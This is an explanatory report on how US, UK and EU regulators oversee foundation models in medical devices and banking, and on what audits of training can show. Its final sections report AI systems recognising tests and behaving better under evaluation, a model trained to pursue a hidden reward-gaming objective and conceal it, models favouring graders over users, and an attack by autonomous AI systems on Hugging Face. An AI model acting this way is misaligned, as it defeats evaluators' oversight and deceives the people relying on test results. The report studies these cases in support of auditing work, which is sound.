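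Under this design, the language model cannot invent an insulin dose, but it could record a glucose reading of 104 as 140, and the algorithm would then calculate the wrong dose. Innolitics considers this kind of error the main remaining risk from the language model. The FDA's summary describes tests with patients and clinicians and extensive software documentation, but no clinical study. The public record does not identify the foundation model, so an outsider cannot tell whether a fault discovered in another product might affect UpDoc.

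More ambitious products are in development. The FDA has granted several generative AI tools "breakthrough" status, which gives a company closer contact with the agency while it develops the product but does not authorise it to sell it. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement from late November, is about software that uses a foundation model to draft radiology reports.

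### Changes agreed in advance

A manufacturer normally controls when its device changes, but if the device uses a foundation model from an outside supplier, the model's developer may start the change (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Evidence collected before the update then describes an earlier version of the product.

The FDA's main tool for planned changes is the predetermined change control plan. In it, the manufacturer describes certain future changes and the tests that each must pass. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The first such plans date from 2020, several years before Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for them. According to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, 10.2 per cent of new AI devices in 2025 had an approved plan.

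UpDoc's change plan allows the company to, among other things, change the default range for blood glucose, add new brands of insulin, translate the app and accept readings from new sensors. Every change must pass all the automated tests and leave the fixed dosing logic intact. The published list of permitted changes does not mention replacing or updating a language model. For a change outside the plan, the company must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it could, US rules require a new application.

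Such plans suit changes that a company can describe beforehand. A device maker can specify that it will add Spanish, but not how a future version of another company's model will respond to a frightened patient. Hall Render also doubts that companies can fully describe changes to generative AI in advance. The FDA has asked for views on alternatives. According to Arnold & Porter (2026), these range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to authorisation by the agency before the change takes effect.

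Repeated testing could catch changes that nobody announced. Innolitics' 2024 article on the discussion paper proposed that device makers rerun a standard test every night. It was written by someone who has lobbied the FDA for such monitoring and whose firm sells related services. Suppose a maker puts the same 1,000 dosing questions to its device each night and normally finds about ten wrong answers. If an update triples the error rate, the next test will find about 30, far more than chance would explain. The maker can then stop using the new version, if its contract lets it keep the old one, without knowing what the developer changed. The test will miss faults that affect only questions it doesn't include.

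### Oversight by observed performance in Utah

Utah is trying a different approach, which relies on a system's record with real patients. In October 2026 it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health evaluates symptoms and prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physician review loosens in three stages:

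| Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 | A physician approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | A physician reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | A physician checks a weekly sample |

This scheme needs no access to the model's training. A physician can judge whether a prescription suits a patient without knowing why the model chose it, as a senior doctor does when supervising a trainee. If the system performs badly, Utah can act on evidence from patients.

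The early stages involve too few patients to rule out rare serious errors. If the system made a serious error with 3 per cent of patients, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing none among the first 100. After 500 patients without a serious error, a rate of up to about 0.6 per cent would remain plausible. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams but not for insulin. The results also apply only to the version of the model that was tested, so an update after the 500th patient could introduce new errors at a stage when physicians are checking only a sample.

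Utah's agreement with Nolla relaxes only specified rules for 12 months and does not endorse the company's technology (Utah Department of Commerce, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Other state and federal laws still apply, and a patient who is physically harmed can seek remedies under them. The agreement therefore does not settle whether Nolla's software is a medical device under federal law.

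The FDA is running a comparable pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use while exempt from needing authorisation before sale. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The August discussion paper raises the same trade-off for devices in general, asking whether closer monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand. Lenz doubts that the FDA will readily agree, since it has suggested this before for other devices but been reluctant to do it in practice.

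### The United Kingdom

Whether a product is a medical device under British law also depends first on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a general chatbot with no medical claims is as hard to regulate as a device there as in the United States. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates devices, while the National Health Service (NHS) can set conditions for what its hospitals buy.

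The two countries may treat the discharge tool differently. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* (2025) covers software that listens to consultations and writes notes. Under this guidance, plain transcription software is unlikely to be a medical device, but a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be one. By that reasoning, a tool that drafts discharge notes could be a device in Britain while an American vendor claims the exemption for decision support.

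The British classification does not guarantee a closer inspection. Class I is the lowest risk class, and for most devices in it, the manufacturer declares that the product complies and registers it with the MHRA. No independent body checks it first. An NHS hospital can ask for more as a condition of purchase, including information about the underlying model. But the vendor can pass on only what the developer has told it, and neither the hospital's contract nor the vendor's registration obliges the developer to disclose more.

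## What financial regulators can reach

US bank supervisors can examine some companies that are not banks, so premise 3, that a sector regulator's powers stop at its own industry, is weaker in finance than in health. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, while the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise state-chartered banks together with the states. Examiners from these federal agencies can read contracts, internal tests, complaints and almost anything else in a bank's files.

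When a bank buys a product built on a foundation model, examiners can hold the bank responsible and leave it to get answers from its supplier. In some cases they can also question the supplier directly, though in 2026 they mostly questioned banks.

### Model risk management

Banks used models to price loans and detect fraud long before language models existed. Model risk is the danger of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. In April 2011 the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on managing this risk, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017. The agencies asked banks to design models soundly, have them independently validated and keep monitoring their outcomes. They also expected "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in it and have enough authority to get it changed.

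When a bank builds a model to estimate how likely a borrower is to default, its developers document the model's purpose, the theory behind it and the data they used to show that the design is sound. They might explain why missed payments predict default and list the past loans that support this. A bank that buys access to a general-purpose model cannot write such a document. The company that developed the model chose the training data and rewards with no particular bank in mind, and most such companies disclose little about either. The bank can document only its own part, such as the instructions it gives the model and the records it connects to it.

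Validation is a check by people who neither built the model nor depend on it. With the default model, they can raise a borrower's income, hold everything else fixed and see whether the estimated risk of default falls. Supervisors already accepted in the 2011 guidance that a bank could validate a model it had bought without seeing all of its workings. Vendors were to supply evidence about design and testing, and banks were to rely more on their own tests where vendors kept details secret. But an assistant that drafts letters accepts any text and may answer the same request differently each time, so a few hundred tests cover much less of what it might do than they would for the default model.

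A bank monitors a credit model by comparing its estimates with what happens later. If the model predicts that 400 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year and 600 do, the bank knows it has a problem. No later event reveals that a letter drafted by a foundation model was wrong, so somebody has to check the letters. If one draft in 10,000 contains another customer's account number, a reviewer who reads 300 random drafts a month has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one that month. An update to the model also puts earlier results out of date. A simple program that compares every account number in a draft with the recipient's file would catch far more of these errors, and the bank could run it without the developer's help.

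Meghji, a former chief innovation officer of the FDIC, lists similar problems: outputs that vary, foundation models the bank did not train, and continuous updates by vendors. He still advises banks to extend their existing process and to document each gap along with the control that compensates for it.

### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The new version, set out in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), still covers development, validation, monitoring and governance. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

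The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of scope because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Generative AI produces text, images or other content, and agentic AI takes actions, such as starting a payment. The scope therefore includes a model that predicts loan defaults but not a generative AI assistant that drafts letters.

The exclusion may have changed less for the assistant than it seems, because the agencies' definition of a model, in both 2011 and 2026, requires output in the form of quantitative estimates, and a letter would not qualify. The exclusion matters more for a language model that reads loan applications and scores each borrower from 1 to 10. That use is riskier than writing letters, and it could have met the 2011 definition.

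Other laws still apply to both uses. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists fair lending law, credit reporting rules and New York's cybersecurity regulation among them. It argues that banks have lost the single framework under which they once defended a model, but are no less regulated. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, also argues that banks must still manage the risks.

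Specialists had mixed reactions. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies streamlined their expectations for banks validating vendors' models. The consultancy Charles River Associates (2026) found that many practitioners welcomed the chance to concentrate on important models, but that some worried about the lack of guidance on generative AI and about the new vendor guidance for banks that depend heavily on outside models. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many AI questions for themselves.

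The agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The request would only gather comments, and they had not issued it by early July, when *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia (2026)) still described it as a plan. In a May speech, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, was still asking which aspects of model risk management should apply to AI and what to expect of banks that use vendors' AI tools (Federal Reserve (2026)). Bowman expected other risk-management practices to cover generative AI in the meantime.

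### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC went further on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. Following an executive order, the OCC now calls AI "Super Intelligence", and the term covers ordinary fraud-detection software as well as frontier models. The OCC wrote the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

The framework has sixteen components, such as privacy, testing and cybersecurity. Its main principle is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Banks may classify their uses of AI by those consequences, how far the system acts on its own and how closely people oversee it, rather than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff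 with internal drafts. By the same reasoning, the letter assistant is riskier if it sends letters itself than if a clerk reads each one first.

This ranking suits risks that depend on how a bank uses a model, but it can miss a fault in the model that affects many uses. Suppose 500 banks use the same model for low-risk drafting and an update makes it more likely to repeat confidential text. Each bank's use would still rank low, so examiners might not look closely at any of them, even though the combined harm could be large.

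The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. It reasons that AI can add to existing risks, such as operational, compliance and credit risk, and that banks should manage it as part of those. An examiner worried about leaked letters would therefore raise this under privacy or operational risk.

The framework also sets no enforceable standards. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster still considers the framework a useful guide to what examiners may look at.

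The OCC lists third-party and vendor risk as one of the sixteen components and groups it with testing, documentation and internal audit under "assurance", the evidence that a bank's controls continue to work. Other headings also cover suppliers. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may adapt its model risk management to its reliance on third-party or continuously updated models, and may revisit its privacy assessment when the model or provider changes. In both cases the bank does the work, and a developer that sells to banks takes on no new duty.

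### What examiners asked in 2026

Without waiting for the framework, the OCC and the Federal Reserve were raising AI in every routine bank examination by the middle of 2026, according to a Reuters report that Tolomia summarises. Examiners asked what technical limits banks had placed on their models, who could step in when a system failed and whether there was a "kill switch" to turn it off. They were mainly gathering facts and had not yet required particular practices.

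Several questions concerned suppliers. Examiners asked whether AI vendors and their subcontractors met standards comparable to the bank's own, and how a bank would stop using a vendor whose system had been compromised. Another concern was whether AI tools used information they had no permission to use, which can put a customer's details in a letter to a stranger.

Regulators had widened their questioning by October. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

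State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, many of them small. In September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook with questions that examiners may ask about AI, documents they may request and tiers for ranking risk, as Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. The shared questions help agencies that have no AI specialists, but only if the bank can answer them. A small bank that gets AI inside a larger software package may not know which foundation model the AI runs on.

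In *Banks are outsourcing their AI strategies to their vendors*, McKenzie (2026) similarly complains that banks across the industry are becoming accountable for systems they did not design and cannot inspect. She recommends that banks ask their vendors harder questions. That works best for a large bank whose business the vendor is afraid to lose.

In September 2026 the agencies also proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk with a version that puts less emphasis on process. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities for them, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The comment period runs until 16 December (Newsroom America, *OCC and Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Guidance*, 2026).

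On the same day, the agencies proposed closer supervision of core service providers, the companies whose software many banks use to keep accounts. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reports the agencies' complaint that these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Banks could say much the same of model developers, but for core providers the agencies proposed to supervise the supplier as well as the bank.

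### Laws that reach suppliers

The US agencies' power over suppliers comes from the Bank Service Company Act of 1962. When a bank outsources certain services, federal banking agencies can regulate and examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. The services include "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Drafting letters to customers is arguably clerical, so an examiner has a good case for inspecting the letter assistant's vendor.

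The case for inspecting the developer is weaker. The Act applies to services that a bank causes someone to perform "by contract or otherwise", which might cover a developer whose model runs whenever the vendor's product drafts a letter. But the Act lets the agencies examine the performance of the service, and a developer could argue that this excludes training, which took place before any bank was involved. An examiner would then have a firm basis for asking how the developer stores the bank's prompts, but a much weaker one for requesting the pretraining data.

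The agencies have applied the Act to general-purpose technology before. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Federal Reserve examiners had visited an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia. No examination of a model developer under the Act is publicly known, but the agencies keep examination reports confidential, so one could have taken place.

Some US agencies cannot inspect the suppliers of the institutions they supervise. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) supervises credit unions, cooperatives that offer much the same services as banks. Congress gave it temporary authority over suppliers in 1998, to prepare for the year 2000 computer problem, and let that authority lapse at the end of 2001. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in May 2025 that the NCUA still lacked this authority and that its guidance on model risk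 covered only interest-rate models. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, has also lacked the power. If a bank and a credit union buy the same letter assistant, a federal examiner can therefore inspect the vendor only because it supplies the bank.

Britain takes a narrower approach. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the financial regulators can then demand information from the supplier, investigate it, give it directions and restrict its services to financial firms. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee found that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers and urged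 it to designate AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

The European Union has made more use of its powers. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the European supervisory authorities designate critical technology suppliers and assign each a lead overseer. The overseer can request documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If a supplier refuses to cooperate, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of refusal, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, a national regulator can tell banks to suspend the service.

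The first list of critical suppliers under DORA, published in November 2025, had 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The cloud businesses were listed because banks depend on their services, not because of how their parent groups train models.

DORA can also affect a developer that no authority has designated as critical. A contract for technology that supports a critical or important function must give both the bank and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. If a bank buys a model directly from its developer for such a function, the supervisor therefore has a contractual right to inspect the developer.

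| Law | Suppliers it covers | Main powers | Use with model developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Service Company Act (US) | Companies that perform certain services for banks | Examine and regulate the service as if the bank performed it | No examination publicly known |
| Critical third parties regime (UK) | Suppliers that the Treasury designates | Demand information, investigate, give directions, restrict services | No supplier of any kind designated by January 2026 |
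| DORA (EU) | Suppliers that the European authorities designate, plus contract terms for others | Request documents, inspect, recommend changes, fine suppliers that refuse to cooperate | Amazon, Google and Microsoft designated for cloud services in November 2025 |

These laws aim mainly to keep financial services running and their data secure, so they fit an outage or a leak better than a false statement. If a model gave customers wrong loan terms but never went offline or leaked data, a supervisor would probably rely on consumer protection law and act against the bank.

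### A client's details in a vendor's product

Suppose a clerk at a national bank finds another client's name and account number in a letter that an AI assistant drafted. The assistant comes from a vendor that fine-tuned a frontier developer's model on the bank's old letters. The number could have come from the bank's database, the vendor's fine-tuning or the developer's training.

The bank might not have to report the incident. It must tell its regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours (Pape 2026, *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks*), but that rule covers incidents that materially disrupt a bank's business or are likely to. One draft that a clerk caught would not normally qualify, so the examiner may hear about it only at the next routine examination, and only if the clerk told somebody.

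The examiner would begin with the bank's logs. If they show that the assistant opened the other client's file just before it wrote the letter, the cause is almost certainly the bank's access settings. If they don't, the examiner can ask whether the number appears in the letters the bank gave the vendor. The vendor can also run the model with the database disconnected. If the model still produces the number, it must have learned it in training.

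| Held by | What the examiner could obtain | Legal basis | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Prompts and drafts, logs of the records opened, letters supplied for fine-tuning, the contract, tests before launch, earlier complaints | General power to examine the bank | The bank may not have kept the logs |
| Vendor | Fine-tuning data, filters for personal details, dates of model updates, names of other banks with the same product | Bank Service Company Act, or audit rights in the bank's contract | The vendor may know little about the base model |
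| Developer, about its service | How it stores and reuses prompts, when it changed the model | The developer's contract with the vendor, or an untested reading of the Act | The bank usually has no contract with the developer |
| Developer, about pretraining | Whether the account number appears in the training data | Probably only the developer's consent | The developer may refuse, or be unable to search easily |

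The examiner could probably solve the case without the developer if the account number came from the database or the fine-tuning letters. The case is harder if the number appears in neither. Thieves might have posted the client's details online after an earlier breach, and the developer's software might have collected them along with other web data. Only the developer could confirm this, so premise 3 is nearly right here. Even then, the examiner would need to ask about only one account number, a much smaller request than access to all the training data.

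Sanneh (2026), in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*, reports that the agencies will limit the sending and storage of highly sensitive information and make more use of on-site reviews. An examiner might therefore read the fine-tuning letters at the bank, where staff can help search them, and take away only notes.

Even without an explanation, the examiner can deal with the risk. The bank could add a check that blocks any account number not in the recipient's file, or stop using the assistant until the vendor finds the fault. Either step protects the bank's clients whatever the cause, but not clients of other banks that use the same model, unless the agencies pass on the warning.

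### Whether the existing tools are enough

Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure banks' AI systems operate safely. He accepts that recent federal guidance did not set rules for how banks use AI.

The leaked letter mostly supports Harker. An examiner can get the logs, the contract and probably the fine-tuning data under laws that predate language models, and can have the bank fix the problem before anyone explains it. But Harker's argument is about whether banks use AI safely, and making one bank safe does not correct the model. An examiner also can't tell from one bank's files what happens when a critical AI provider changes its model, suffers an outage or becomes difficult to replace, a question the Consumer Bankers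 Association raises in *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*.

Critics are more worried that examiners will not use the powers they have. An examiner's usual formal response to a fault is a "matter requiring attention", a notice that tells the bank to correct it. The OCC and the FDIC have set a higher threshold for such notices and for enforcement actions, so that examiners concentrate on material financial risks rather than process and documentation (Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*). At the Federal Reserve, Bowman has prioritized matters that could cause a bank to fail, and Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that she wants lighter supervision of low-risk uses of AI.

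Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has called on the agencies to scrap the new limits, warning that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks (Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*). The federal agencies have spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

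One argument for the limits is that time spent on missing paperwork leaves examiners less time for bad loans, which are more likely to ruin a bank. But when a bank buys in AI, a gap in the paperwork is often the first sign of trouble. Suppose an examiner finds that a vendor cannot say which version of a model drafted last month's letters. Nobody has lost money, so the examiner may find it hard to justify a formal notice. If the next version leaks a thousand clients' details, the examiner will have clear grounds for a notice, but the bank will have no record of what changed.

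## What an audit of training would involve

A bank examiner can require a bank to block stray account numbers without finding out why the model wrote them. Premise 4 is that such checks can't be enough, because checking for wrong doses and leaked letters requires examining how the developer trained the model. Whether that is true depends on what an auditor can learn from each kind of access.

### Levels of access

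*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only ask a system questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights and internal activity, and lets the auditor train it further. Outside-the-box access covers related material, such as training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

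The table applies these levels to the wrong dose and the leaked letter.

| Access | Questions about the wrong dose | Questions about the leaked letter |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | How often does the model get doses wrong? | Does the model complete a letter the auditor already has? |
| Some internal information (grey-box) | How much probability did the model give to the correct dose? | Does the model find a customer's real account number more probable than other numbers? |
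| Internal workings (white-box) | Does the model's internal activity give warning of an error? | Has the model stored the number, even if a filter hides it? |
| Records (outside-the-box) | Did post-training reward guesses? Did the data contain the correct dose? | Did the training data contain the letter, and how many times? |

Casper and colleagues object to audits that rely on outputs alone. An auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor picks. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If the bank's assistant has a filter that removes account numbers, the auditor sees letters without them and can't tell whether the model has memorised any. A user might still get past the filter by asking for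 a number spelled out in words.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" concludes that deeper access allows "substantially more scrutiny than black-box access alone", which is a weaker claim than premise 4. The paper's list of methods also counts against a literal reading of the premise, because access to records does not by itself let an auditor question the model. An auditor who had read every file on post-training would know what the developer rewarded, but not what the model had learned from it.

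Both sides of this dispute have a stake in it. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests frontier models and would benefit from deeper access. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

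*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to output tests. It argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. The same tests work on any kind of model, and auditors can repeat them easily. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than black-box access.

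Developers worry that deeper access could expose their models to theft. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the auditor run any procedure on a model through an interface that prevents copying of its weights. Secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality could protect the training records.

### Scores and reward schemes

Output tests can measure how often the assistant gets a dose wrong, which matters most to a hospital, and they can also measure calibration. Suppose an auditor asks for a dose and a confidence level on 2,000 questions, and 500 of the answers are given with 95 per cent confidence. About 475 of those should be right. If only 400 are, the hospital can't use the model's stated confidence to decide which answers a pharmacist should check.

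These scores do not show why the model makes errors. To investigate the cause, an auditor could inspect the reward scheme, meaning the rules or the reward model that graded answers during post-training. For example, the auditor could give the reward model the same question with three replies: the correct dose, a wrong dose in an equally confident tone, and "I don't know". Suppose the average rewards are 1, 0.2 and 0.3. A confidently stated dose with a chance c of being right would then receive c + 0.2 × (1 − c) on average, which is more than the 0.3 for "I don't know" whenever c is above 12.5 per cent. Such a scheme would encourage the model to state a dose even if it had only a one-in-seven chance of being right.

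Kalai and colleagues had to infer this kind of incentive from public benchmarks. An auditor with access to the reward model could measure it, but would still have to test the outputs because a developer may combine many rewards. The reward scheme matters most to someone who wants the developer to fix the fault, while a health regulator that only wants to keep an error-prone assistant out of children's wards can act on the error rate.

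### How many tests are enough

Output tests become expensive when an error is rare but serious. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent confident that an assistant gives a wrong dose less than once in 10,000 requests. If the true error rate is p, the chance of getting n independent answers without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The regulator needs that chance to be no more than 5 per cent when p is 1 in 10,000:

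n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 29,956

The assistant therefore has to answer about 30,000 questions without a mistake. One mistake raises the requirement by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Questions needed with no errors | Questions needed with one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

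A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 500 hours to mark 30,000 answers, though software could check most doses against a reference table. A good product can also fail the test. An assistant that makes one error in 100,000 answers, a tenth of the error rate the regulator allows, still has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000.

The result holds only for the conditions the auditor tested. If 300 of the 30,000 questions concern newborns, a perfect score on those rules out an error rate of 1 in 100 for newborns, but not a lower one. Rewording 300 questions a hundred times each gives much weaker evidence than asking 30,000 different questions, because a model that gets one version wrong will probably get others wrong too.

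An auditor cannot work out from a reward scheme or dataset whether a model's error rate is 1 in 10,000. Casper and colleagues point out that training records can still help the auditor choose which questions to ask. If the training data contains little about doses for newborns, the auditor can ask several thousand questions about those and fewer about doses for adults. Hospital use can also provide evidence. A hospital group that makes a million requests a year makes 30,000 of them in 11 days, but somebody has to check the answers.

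### Models that recognise a test

An output test is also misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research assessed Google's Gemini 4 Argon for covert actions and deception in October 2026. The model misbehaved significantly less often than its predecessors. But it also mentioned much more often that it might be in an evaluation, once writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" in its reasoning, and this reduced Apollo's confidence in the improvement.

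That weakens the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box audit results are guaranteed to reflect how a system behaves in practice. However, Apollo was testing for deception, so its finding does not show that a model calculates doses more carefully when it is being tested. A regulator can reduce the risk by mixing test questions with real requests, or by running the assistant in a hospital with its answers hidden from staff, as the FDA has proposed.

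Ordinary use can reveal failures that formal tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. The company found these failures by watching the model at work, which is another reason to doubt that finding them requires examining training.

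### The search for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides the best experimental support for premise 4. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model on invented documents about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it had apparently learned a general objective of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it not to admit this.

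Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only question the model and did not find it.

This experiment involved only four teams and one model. The three successful teams had both weights and data, so their success does not show which of the two an auditor needs. The training data also contained documents that explicitly described the reward models' supposed flaws, and a real developer's data is unlikely to contain such a direct clue.

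A similar objective can arise without anyone planting it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) says that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models increasingly favour what graders prefer over what users ask for as reinforcement learning progresses. An auditor who suspected this in a medical assistant would have good reason to ask for the reward scheme.

The experiment is less relevant to faults such as wrong doses and leaked letters, because the fourth team did not know what it was looking for. A health regulator knows what a wrong dose looks like and can test for it directly. Access to training matters more for faults that nobody has thought of yet.

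### Planted records

A model that fails to complete a customer's letter may still have memorised it, because another prompt might have worked. Test records planted in the training data, known as canaries, provide better evidence. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much a model has memorised them.

Suppose the bank's vendor is about to fine-tune a model on old letters. It adds a letter to a fictitious customer with a random eight-digit account number. After training, the auditor calculates how probable the model finds that letter with the planted number and with every other possible number, and ranks the results. A planted number that comes first has a rank of 1. The exposure, measured in bits, is:

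exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank)

There are 100 million eight-digit numbers, and log₂ of 100 million is about 26.6. If the planted number ranks 1,000th, its exposure is 26.6 − 10.0 = 16.6.

| Rank of the planted number | Exposure | Chance of ranking at least this high without memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.6 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 16.6 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 million | 6.6 | 1 in 100 |
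| 50 million | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Each extra bit of exposure halves the probability that the planted number would rank so high by chance. The auditor can test a random sample instead of scoring all 100 million numbers. If the planted number ranks above all 10,000 others in a sample, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that its exposure is above about 11.7, by the same reasoning as for error-free doses.

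The vendor should plant many such numbers, since a single one could rank highly by luck. It could include 20 once each and another 20 in 24 letters each, to imitate two years of monthly statements. If only the repeated numbers have high exposure, the vendor needs to deal with repetition before it trains on real records.

The auditor should also try to extract the planted numbers through the finished assistant, with its filters on, because a stranger may be unable to obtain a number even when its exposure is high.

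This method needs the probabilities the model assigns to words and the cooperation of whoever trains it, but not a full examination of the training. A bank can require this in its contract with a vendor. For pretraining, the developer would have to plant the records before the run began. An outsider could post invented records on the web and test later models for them, but low exposure would not show whether the model had failed to memorise the records or the developer had never collected them.

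Canaries measure how readily a training method memorises records of a certain kind, but they cannot show whether the developer's data contains a particular customer's account number. Someone has to search the data to find that out, so premise 4 is right about this question. The developer could run the search under supervision and report the number of matches.

### Evaluators inside the companies

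Outsiders have only recently begun to see much of how frontier models develop. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that external evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo argues that such tests could not have caught the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face, because the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment.

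Anthropic began hosting independent evaluators in October, starting with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it lets evaluators examine the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto publication (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

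Anthropic likens the team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because METR is there by invitation and lacks a bank examiner's legal mandate.

METR's reports of 5 November show both the value of this access and its limits. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But after seeing extensive private data, METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider who only questioned the models would have found it hard to challenge Anthropic on this.

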